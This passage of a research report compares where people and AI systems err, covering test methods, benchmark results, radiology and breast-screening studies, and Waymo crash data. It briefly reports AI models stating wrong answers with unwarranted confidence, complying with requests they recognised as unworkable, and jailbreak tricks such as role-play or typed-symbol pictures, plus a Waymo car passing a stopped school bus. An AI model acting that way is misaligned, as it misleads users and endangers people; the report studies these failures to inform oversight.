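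In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) applied this method and a more flexible one, logistic regression, to a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. They compared students with 20 runs of each of six chatbots. On one chemistry question about a diagram of particles, 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs were correct. On another, about the conservation of matter, 48% of students and 98% of chatbot runs were correct. Two chemistry specialists judged that the chatbots did better where fixed rules determine the answer, and worse on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. The specialists examined only the flagged questions, so some unflagged questions may have the same features.

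To check for false positives, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen students 50 times. Mantel–Haenszel still sometimes flagged many questions. Logistic regression flagged none on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged three questions on which success was only weakly related to success on the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend using logistic regression and leaving out such questions. They also report that the two methods disagreed considerably. The methods gave opposite directions for all 20 questions that both flagged, which looks like a reversed sign in one analysis rather than statistical noise. The raw scores on the particle diagram fit the logistic regression result.

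These methods show which questions are relatively hard for AI systems or for people, but not who answers them more reliably. A question can be relatively hard for an AI that still answers it more reliably than most people do. The methods also require people and AI systems with similar total scores, so they don't work for an AI that gets nearly everything right, because no people score that high. Repeated runs of one chatbot are not independent test-takers, so 120 runs of six chatbots provide less information than 120 students.

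### Labelling errors by kind and severity

Two people labelling the same error can easily disagree about its type unless they have written rules. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides a protocol for labelling failed runs of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The protocol distinguishes, for example, inventing a fact, misreading evidence, and choosing badly despite having adequate information. A trial on 20 runs exposed 14 places where the categories did not fit. Labellers also need a rule for deciding where an error occurred. In 37 of 88 runs, the AI labeller put the origin of the failure earlier than the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. Both can be correct, because the origin is where things first went wrong, while the decisive step is the one whose correction would have saved the run.

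High agreement between labellers can be misleading because some of it can occur by chance, which is also why researchers adjusted error consistency for chance. Zhou and colleagues report that an AI labeller agreed with two people 88% of the time on average across 17 kinds of error, slightly more than the two people agreed with each other. If each kind of error applied to a tenth of the runs, two labellers who each assigned it to a random tenth would agree 82% of the time.

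Labels can also show how badly an answer went wrong. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave models requests that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. They distinguished between models that never identified the problem, those that identified it late, and those that identified it but complied anyway. A reviewer might spot the last kind of error more easily because the answer mentions the problem.

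Severity is a separate matter because it concerns the harm an error causes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* defines a serious failure by comparison with a competent person working without AI. This definition helps identify errors the AI introduced, but competent people also make fatal mistakes, so a hospital would need to grade harm directly. Its graders should not know whether the AI or the person made each error, because they might judge one source's errors more harshly.

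Grading can reverse a comparison. Suppose the errors in type B divide as follows:

| Type B errors | Missed bleeds | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI wrong | 0 | 55 |
| Only the person wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 20 |

On type B, the AI makes 80 errors and the person 30, but the person misses ten bleeds and the AI five. If a missed bleed is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm, the person does more harm despite making far fewer errors. The McNemar result for type B is correct about error rates, but it doesn't settle who should read those scans. The missed bleeds are too few to settle it either. Only the person missed five of them and only the AI missed none, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 in an exact binomial test.

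### What makes a human baseline fair

Published human scores often come with few details about who took the test or how they took it. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests made up of questions about images. Just over half gave no human score, another 28% gave one without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. In their own experiment, 13 of 20 models outscored people who glimpsed the images, but only six outscored people who read the question first and took their time.

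*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to report how many people took the human test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any important differences from the AI test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's guidance on comparing AI with human abilities, recommends giving people and AI the same tasks, instructions, answer format and tools. It also recommends showing where the AI falls in the range of human scores instead of comparing it only with an average. Because the guidance is meant to measure general ability, it proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A hospital assessing AI for radiology should instead test the radiologists who would do the job.

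Testing people and AI under equal conditions is best for explaining why their errors differ. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI (2026)* gave people and GPT-4o identical packets of evidence about future scientific advances, and people forecast better. Better access to information cannot explain that gap, although GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models. For a decision about oversight, though, people should be tested under the conditions of the job. If a radiologist will have the patient's history and the AI will not, a test that withholds the history from the radiologist would understate how many of the AI's errors the radiologist can correct.

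The way a test is displayed can also affect how many errors people make. Kang and colleagues found that three tests full of fine detail supplied 76% of the questions that people missed and the stronger models got right, but only 30% of all questions. The participants could not zoom in, and some targets may have been too small to see on their screens. Those failures would count as human errors in a joint table of human and AI results, but a hospital could not use them to judge radiologists who can enlarge a scan.

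Some human baselines are set by the best performers. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares AI with the five people who solved each puzzle fastest, some of whom may have had help from AI. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, gave experts the same computing power, time limit and coding assistant as the AI systems, but did not let the experts use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and only the best attempt counted. If two experts each succeed on 60% of tasks independently, at least one of them succeeds on 84%.

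Comparing an AI with a panel instead of one person also raises the standard. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* (2026) puts a single expert at 2.54 on its scale of ability and a committee of experts at 2.97, so a model at 2.8 would outperform the single expert but not the committee. If three people each had the example's 12% error rate and made independent errors, their majority answer would be wrong in about 4% of cases. Real colleagues make some of the same errors, so a majority vote would reduce their error rate less. A hospital that plans to have one radiologist check each scan should compare the AI with one radiologist.

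The choice of cases can favour either humans or AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of simple tasks, had four people try each of 315 questions, and they were right 80.3% of the time. It then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had solved. On the 136 questions in the final test, the same people's accuracy was 90.8%. New participants would probably score lower, because the questions were selected using the original participants' answers. Wu and colleagues kept questions because a model had failed them, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in everyday use.

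### Wrong reference answers

An error in the reference answers affects the AI and the person at the same time. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong reference turns every right answer into an apparent error and every error into an apparent success. The effect on the joint table depends on which cases have the wrong references:

| | Correct references | 20 wrong at random | 40 repeat the person's mistake |
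|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 820 | 805 | 820 |
| Only the AI right | 80 | 79 | 40 |
| Only the person right | 60 | 61 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 55 | 40 |
| AI error rate | 10% | 11.6% | 14% |
| Person's error rate | 12% | 13.4% | 8% |
| Error consistency | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Random mistakes in the references mostly add errors that the AI and the person appear to share but didn't make, so the two look more alike than they are. These mistakes distort low error rates most. If 2% of the references for type A were wrong, the AI would appear to make about 35 errors instead of 20.

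References distort the comparison more when they repeat human mistakes. In the last column, on 40 cases that the AI got right, the person who provided the references made the same mistakes as the person being tested. The tested person then appears much better than the AI, and error consistency stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the problem. This could easily happen if both people had the same training.

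Asking more people only partly solves the problem. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that people often disagreed with the single answer marked correct in common AI tests, and recommends using people's actual responses as the reference. That makes sense for measuring whether AI is human-like, but for oversight it would hide any mistake that most people make, because the majority's answer would count as correct.

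The question can also be faulty. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory (2026)* compared chatbots with 267 physics students, and GPT-5.2 consistently failed one question because of a fault in the English translation. *Humanity's First Exam* had a reviewer examine every human answer that differed from the reference, to separate people's mistakes from ambiguous questions and wrong references. An organisation should check both human and AI answers this way, because rechecking only the AI's apparent errors would remove some false errors from its count but leave similar ones in the human count. It should also recheck some cases where both seemed right, because both answers may match a wrong reference.

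## Do AI systems fail on cases that people get right?

AI systems do fail on some cases that most people get right, but how often depends heavily on the task and the model. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that large language models also make different kinds of mistakes than people do. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of what they know, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing. Schneier and Sanders describe a language model's errors as strange and scattered across topics. For example, they say a model may be as likely to make a calculus mistake as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and that it presents its wrong answers with as much confidence as its correct ones.

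If Schneier and Sanders are right, safeguards built around human mistakes will often miss AI ones. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people get careless after doing the same task for too long. With scattered errors, an organisation would not know where to look. There would be no group like type B in the head-scan example, the kind of patient that accounted for most of the AI's errors, so a person would have to check either everything or a random sample. But Schneier and Sanders gave examples rather than measurements, and they were writing about the models of early 2025.

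### Simple tasks that models fail

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models, the newest of them versions of GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing. The study rated each case by how hard people expected it to be. Models failed more often on the cases that people expected to be hard, so human intuition was a useful guide to where they would fail. But on almost every task, the models made errors on even the easiest cases, and newer models had improved mainly on the harder ones.

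Those models date from 2020 to 2023, and newer models are much more reliable on easy text questions. *Humanity's First Exam*, from Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, provides the most detailed recent evidence. It tested 18 models, including the strongest public ones of late 2026, on 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same skill. One seed asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

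Each model answered every prompt six times, and two of the resulting scores matter most here. *Pass@1* is the share of single attempts that are right. *Family pass^4* is the chance of getting sixteen attempts right in a row, four on each of the family's four prompts. If a model was right on c of its six attempts at a prompt, the chance that four of those attempts, picked at random, are all right is:

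(ways to choose 4 of the c right attempts) / (ways to choose 4 of all 6 attempts, which is 15)

Multiplying this figure across the four prompts gives the family's score. If a model is right every time on three prompts and five times out of six on the fourth, its pass@1 for the family is 96%. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts at the fourth prompt exclude the failure, so its family pass^4 is 33%.

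The top five models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop is inevitable because one failure in sixteen attempts fails the whole family. A model that was right on 97% of attempts and failed at random would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The top models did much better because they tended to fail repeatedly on the same prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest score, was right on 97.8% of single attempts and had a 97.5% chance of being right four times in a row on the same prompt, which means it got nearly every prompt either right every time or wrong every time.

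One remedy that Schneier and Sanders suggest is to ask a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combine the answers. Repeating the question in identical words would do almost nothing for GPT-6.2 Astra. Rewording it might help, because when one of the twelve best models failed any of the four prompts in a family, it usually failed only one. The exam doesn't test this directly, though, since some variants have different correct answers.

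Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers, and 58% of the exam's prompts included images. The most common visual errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). These figures are approximate because the errors were sorted by Claude Fable 5.2, one of the tested models. A second model's sorting gave almost the same share for visual errors. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with vision than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks and by 3 points on visual ones.

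People were right on 76% of the mathematical and symbolic seeds and 84% of the visual ones, while the models averaged 98% and 83%. Across 19 narrower categories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so categories that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models were weak at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest categories for people.

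However, the human figures in this correlation cover 315 candidate seeds, while the model figures cover only the 136 that the designers kept, so a category's two accuracies can't be compared directly. The order of the categories is probably sound, since the five models used in writing the exam showed the same order on all 315. The designers also kept only prompts that at least one model in their trial group had failed, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, even though 16 of the 18 models came out after the designers had finished collecting prompts.

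Some people also fail on cases that "people get right". At least three of four people had solved each retained seed, yet individual human answers on those seeds were right only 90.8% of the time. The average over all 18 models on the same seeds works out at about 90%, and the top models made fewer errors per attempt than one person did. Nobody asked people to answer every variant four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. Still, at least one model failed at least once on 60 of the 86 seeds that all four people solved, although the 18 models made six attempts each, which gave them 108 chances to fail on each seed.

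The gap can be much larger on tasks that require looking at an image repeatedly. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave models and three people 85 problems, such as following a tangled rope past a series of labels or counting the patches of cloth that match a template. They designed the images so that no short description would contain the answer. The people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best model they tested, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. AI agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code scored 25% to 51%. The gap was far too large to explain by the three people being unusually good. It may have narrowed since the test in July 2026, because both models have had successors.

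### Are the errors scattered?

The failures are concentrated in visual tasks, which is evidence against the idea that AI errors fall evenly across topics. GPT-4o mini, a model from the period Schneier and Sanders were writing about, was also much weaker in some areas of mathematics than in others.

Language models also repeat the same kinds of errors. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes simple filters that detect common mistakes in a model's output. For one small model writing code in a specialised language, three filters caught 52% of all errors, and a filter that only looked for three non-existent operations caught 35%. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) grouped errors in mathematical reasoning by meaning and found that language models' errors formed tighter clusters than people's. Both results suggest that a reviewer who has seen a model's typical mistakes would recognise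 many of its later ones, though neither shows which questions the model will get wrong.

*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (Sugiura, Yamada et al., 2025) compared GPT-4o with players of a Japanese quiz app on 3,968 questions. GPT-4o was right on 96.6% of questions whose answer had its own Wikipedia article and 87.3% of those whose answer had no entry. People's accuracy barely differed between the two groups, at 41.9% and 40.5%. The paper also reports that models had more trouble with numerical answers, but GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by less than three percentage points on only 141 such questions, which could be chance.

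An organisation could not easily use the Wikipedia finding to choose cases for review, because no one can check whether the answer has an article until they know the answer. The finding is also no reason to prefer people on those questions, because GPT-4o still did far better than they did. The human scores are low partly because players on the app race to buzz in and answer before they have seen the whole question.

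*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compares language models with human players on 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players form words from seven letters. About 91% of players found "data", but models missed it 94% of the time across 39 set-ups (versions and settings of three model families). The models also missed "loll" and "papa", and Tuck and Verma suggest that models overlook common words with doubled or repeated letters. They noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs testing on new words. The game also offers hints, which may have helped players find words. Of the 39 set-ups, 30 used fairly small models from one family, Qwen3, so the miss rates mostly describe those models.

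The idea of scattered errors holds up better within a narrow type of question. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three in the same family. However, different models often failed the same prompt, even though the four look about equally easy to a person and a failure on one must seem random. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt. It had 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three had 11 failures combined. Something about that prompt made it hard for models, though the designers had checked it and found nothing ambiguous.

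A reviewer could reasonably expect more errors on images than on text, but would have little chance of guessing which images the models would get wrong. People's sense of difficulty doesn't help with that guess. The seeds that all four people solved were, if anything, slightly harder for the models than those that only three solved.

### Do models show signs of not knowing?

Whether a model's confidence drops when it is wrong depends on the model and on how researchers measure confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found little difference between models' confidence in their right and wrong answers, much as Schneier and Sanders claim. However, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong positive relationship between stated confidence and accuracy. On the easiest version of one task, models were underconfident, stating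 80.5% confidence on average but answering correctly 92% of the time. They became overconfident as the task got harder, and people show the same pattern.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) directly compares 15 models with only one person. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. The human tester scored 0.105 and the two best models scored about the same, but five models did worse than the guesser would. The claim that models are as confident when wrong as when right is therefore false for some current models and close to true for others.

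People can also show that they don't know by not answering. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided questions or produced something that was not an answer, while later ones usually gave a plausible wrong answer instead. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. It is unclear whether such hedging would warn a reviewer, because nobody counted how often the models hedged when they were right.

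In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote Dutch word puzzles with three clues to different meanings of one word. *Advocaat*, for example, is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog, and the surname of a football coach. The best human solver did not get 79 puzzles right at first marking, and had left 47 of those blank. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, did not get 28 right and gave no answer to only 7 of them, each time because it ran out of room while repeatedly considering the same candidates. A reviewer would see at once that the person needed help with the 47 blank puzzles, but most of the model's errors looked like any other answer.

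### How often is only the person right?

Van Noord and Voors collected three human answers to each of 200 puzzles, which makes it possible to see how two models from different years did on puzzles that people found easy or hard:

| Human answers that were right | Puzzles | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
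| Two | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

Both models did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol also solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all three people missed. Van Noord and Voors examined those puzzles and could not find a single reason for its success.

The table also gives the opportunity and the override risk for a person picked at random from the three. The opportunity is the share of people who were right in each row times the share of the model's answers that were wrong, averaged over all the puzzles. With GPT-4.1, the person was right and the model wrong on about 15% of puzzles. With GPT-5.6 Sol, this fell to about 3%, while the override risk rose from 21% to 38%. The newer model made fewer errors, and the share of them that people could correct (the catch rate) fell from 38% to 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed on some puzzles that everyone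 solved, but these were fewer than three in 200.

People and AI systems can be about equally accurate and still fail on different questions. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested AI agents and people on 500 questions about collections of documents. People and an agent using Gemini 3 Pro were each right on about 82% of them, but their error consistency was only 0.24. On 107 questions only one of the two was right, and about half the time it was the person, or roughly one question in ten overall. When only the person failed, the cause was usually a misunderstanding (64%), whereas when only the agent failed, it had failed to find the right material about as often as it had misunderstood it (43% each). An organisation using that agent could gain a lot from a person who checks whether it has found the right document.

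### Are the errors strange?

Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some odd behaviour in language models is more human than it seems. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, but they also change people's answers to opinion polls. Some tricks that get models to break their rules resemble those that work on people, such as pretending to be someone else. Others would not work on people, such as spelling out a forbidden request in pictures made of typed symbols.

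Many of the failures in *Humanity's First Exam* were ordinary mistakes. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element (32% according to a second AI judge). In another 8%, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the one given, or accepted a false premise. People made these mistakes too. When one question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty.

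LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, compared wrong answers in much more detail. They used ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few example pairs the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, they started with a short computer program that solved the puzzle correctly and had a language model change a few lines. They kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the same wrong answer. This gave them a rule that the person or model might have been following.

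The method reproduced about half of the human errors and 52% to 63% of the errors by two openly available AI models. People and models both tended to use rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, the solver had to recolour the least common shape, but the most frequent wrong human answer could come from recolouring the shape furthest to the right, which worked in the first two examples and failed in the third. Picking the wrong feature in this way was the most common kind of error for both people and models. When a model was more accurate than people, a classifier could not reliably distinguish its faulty rules from theirs.

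People and models made these similar mistakes on different puzzles, however. Across 400 puzzles, the correlation between human and model success rates was only 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between models. This is promising for oversight by a person who solves each puzzle separately, because they will often be right where the model is wrong. A reviewer who only reads the model's answer may miss more of these errors, since a rule that fits two examples out of three is easy to accept. The method could not reproduce roughly half of the errors, and these may include stranger ones.

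People and models also go wrong on the same everyday reasoning questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* asked 142 people and 46 models about situations such as turning on a stove while the food is on the table. When the food was coffee, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder. When it was stew, fewer than 1% did. The same kind of change in wording also affected the models' answers. Across the 22 combinations of question type and format, gemma-4-12b's answers had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy.

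Lapses of attention don't fully explain the human errors. When a second group of people answered some questions twice, those who were wrong the first time had almost four times the odds of being wrong the second time. Some defended their wrong answers. Asking the same person to look again would therefore leave many of these errors uncorrected, just as repeating a prompt does with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The strongest models resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people made. GPT-5.2 was right on 87% of the questions and people on 71%, so the share of questions where a person could override a correct answer with a wrong one was 16 percentage points larger than the share where a person could correct the model's mistake.

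## What do comparisons in medicine, driving and software show?

Puzzles and exams can't show whether an AI system's errors are more dangerous than a person's, because a wrong answer harms no one. In medicine, driving and software, researchers have compared AI systems with people doing their ordinary work, and some have sorted the errors by kind or severity. But the AI systems and the people rarely judged the same cases, so few of these comparisons provide the data for a joint outcome table.

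### Chest X-rays

In a 2024 study in the journal *Radiology*, Plesner and colleagues compared a commercial AI tool with radiologists' routine reports on the chest X-rays of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists in chest imaging reread the X-rays and found something worth reporting on 1,231 of them. The reports had missed 158 of those, which gives a sensitivity (the share of abnormal X-rays recognised as abnormal) of 87.2%. The AI tool gives each X-ray a probability of being abnormal, so its sensitivity depends on the cut-off that its users choose. Plesner's team chose the cut-off that matched the reports, so the AI also missed 158. A specialist then graded the misses by severity:

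| Severity of the miss | AI | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The AI made almost twice as many critical misses as the reports. Its weighted total is higher under any weighting that gives more serious misses more weight. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, for example, the total is 503 for the AI and 372 for the reports. There are few critical misses, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 even if no X-ray appears in both counts, and a lower one if some do.

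A lower cut-off makes the AI flag more X-rays, so it misses fewer abnormal ones but also flags more normal ones. To miss as few critical findings as the radiologists' reports did, the AI needed a sensitivity of 95.4%. At that level it missed about 57 X-rays in all, about a third as many as the radiologists. At 98% sensitivity it cleared only about half of the normal X-rays, and a radiologist would have to look at the rest.

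The radiologists may have done better on critical findings because they usually have the patient's history and earlier images. They may also have left some trivial findings out of their reports on purpose, and the study would count those as misses.

The number of human misses found also depends on how researchers look for them. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, ran AI software on 25,104 X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre in the Netherlands, after radiologists had signed off their reports. One program examined the image, another read the report, and the software flagged any disagreement about a short list of findings. It flagged 5,289 X-rays, or 21.1%. A radiologist employed by the software's vendor spent about three seconds on each and kept 47. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of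 these as clinically relevant misses: 25 lung nodules, six collapsed lungs and four consolidations, which are areas where something other than air fills the lung.

About one disagreement in 150 therefore revealed an important finding that the radiologist had missed. Some of the others came from the program that read the reports, not from the AI that examined the images. In a sample of the flagged reports, 18% used vague phrases such as "known extensive disease", which the program could not match to a finding even if the radiologist had seen it. The reviewer immediately dismissed most of the disagreements as false, so an organisation that treated every disagreement as a human error would almost always be wrong.

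The 35 misses amount to 0.14% of all the X-rays. In the Danish study, reports had critical or significant misses on 58 of 1,961 X-rays, or 3%. Two earlier studies that Topff and colleagues cite found relevant misses on 2.4% and 11.3% of selected X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal. These studies differ in their patients, definitions and methods. Plesner's specialists reread every X-ray, while the Dutch study could find only those misses that the AI flagged and a reviewer recognised within seconds. It could not find what both the AI and the radiologist had missed, and it did not count what the AI alone had missed. Therefore, 0.14% is a minimum for human misses, and the study can't show whether the AI or the radiologists miss more.

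Most of the Dutch misses were subtle. All six collapsed lungs were small, and 12 of the 25 nodules measured less than a centimetre. They could still be serious, since one nodule was ovarian cancer that had spread.

### Breast screening

The strongest medical evidence comes from a randomised trial in breast screening, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). It assigned about 106,000 Swedish women either to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support, so it compares two ways of working rather than an AI with a person. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

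*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports interim results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, gives later figures of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it, and reports that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

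Finding more cancers is an improvement only if those cancers would have caused harm. According to the position paper, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a benefit. In the trial's detection results, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, the AI group had 76 more cancers than the other group. Of these, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ (not grown into the surrounding tissue). Some in situ cancers would never have caused symptoms, so some of the additional in situ diagnoses may have led only to unnecessary treatment.

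Researchers measure how many cancers screening missed by counting *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, show 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. This 12% reduction could easily be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was not worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, while specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) was 98.5% in both. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, 43 compared with 59. That difference could also be due to chance (p about 0.11), but it gives no sign that the AI group's extra detections came with more missed aggressive cancers.

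The trial can't show what the AI would have missed alone, because a radiologist read every mammogram. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study using Norwegian screening data, reports the software's own scores. A newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share stayed at about 45%. The upgrade therefore improved the AI's accuracy mainly on cancers that radiologists already caught, and added little to its value as a check on their work. Some interval cancers aren't visible on the earlier mammogram, which limits how far any version could improve.

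These results may not carry over to other screening programmes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, points out that the randomised evidence for higher detection comes from one trial of one AI system in one country. The review also pooled studies of AI working alone. On average, the AI had an 89% chance of scoring a random mammogram with cancer above a random healthy one, but in a new setting the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%.

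### Crash rates of driverless cars

The largest comparison is in driving. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. By this measure, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on three Waymo crashes against about 58 expected, so the true reduction could be from 85% to 99%.

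Waymo also breaks the injury crashes down by type. The intervals in this table follow from the counts and treat the benchmark as exact:

| Type of injury crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
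| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90–100%) |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | 59% (37–73%) |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

None of these crash types is more common with Waymo, but the mix is very different. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those in the benchmark. Among crashes severe enough to set off an airbag, the reductions in head-on collisions (9 against 13 expected) and secondary crashes (19 against 30 expected) were not statistically significant.

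Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault, so its totals don't show how often its cars made driving errors. A robotaxi hit from behind while waiting at a red light counts as much as one that runs into the car ahead. Human drivers and Waymo's cars also never faced the same situations, so crash rates can't show how often a person would have avoided one of Waymo's crashes.

### Objections to the human benchmark

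Many crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises its human benchmark for injury crashes by assuming that 32% go unreported, a national estimate given without an uncertainty interval. Without this adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, but the reduction in front-to-rear crashes would fall from 48% to about 23%. Waymo doesn't adjust its benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so they may be too low and make human drivers look safer than they are.

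The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis may want to compare them with everyone now on the road. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober, attentive taxi driver needs a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, which Waymo doesn't have because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The benchmark adjusts for location but not time of day, and it leaves out freeways.

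Two other objections appear to matter less: human drivers often have older cars with fewer safety features, and robotaxis spend some of their time empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. On the first, an insurance study that Waymo cites found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for all human-driven cars, and 90% fewer than for recent models. On the second, Waymo replies that crashes with airbag deployments, which do not depend on anyone being in the car, fell by about as much as injury crashes. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles for a separate result on fatal crashes.

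The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It covered 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The researchers removed duplicate reports and kept the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the figure is based on few crashes.

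This study supports Waymo's main claim with a different method, but it isn't fully independent evidence because it relies on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. The US government requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Other companies don't supply their mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said the current data system is too weak to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars.

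### Passing stopped school buses

Crash statistics do not include traffic violations that cause no crash. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened its investigation. By November, schools in Austin had documented 19 such violations. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked whether the company had stopped driving during school pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district had requested.

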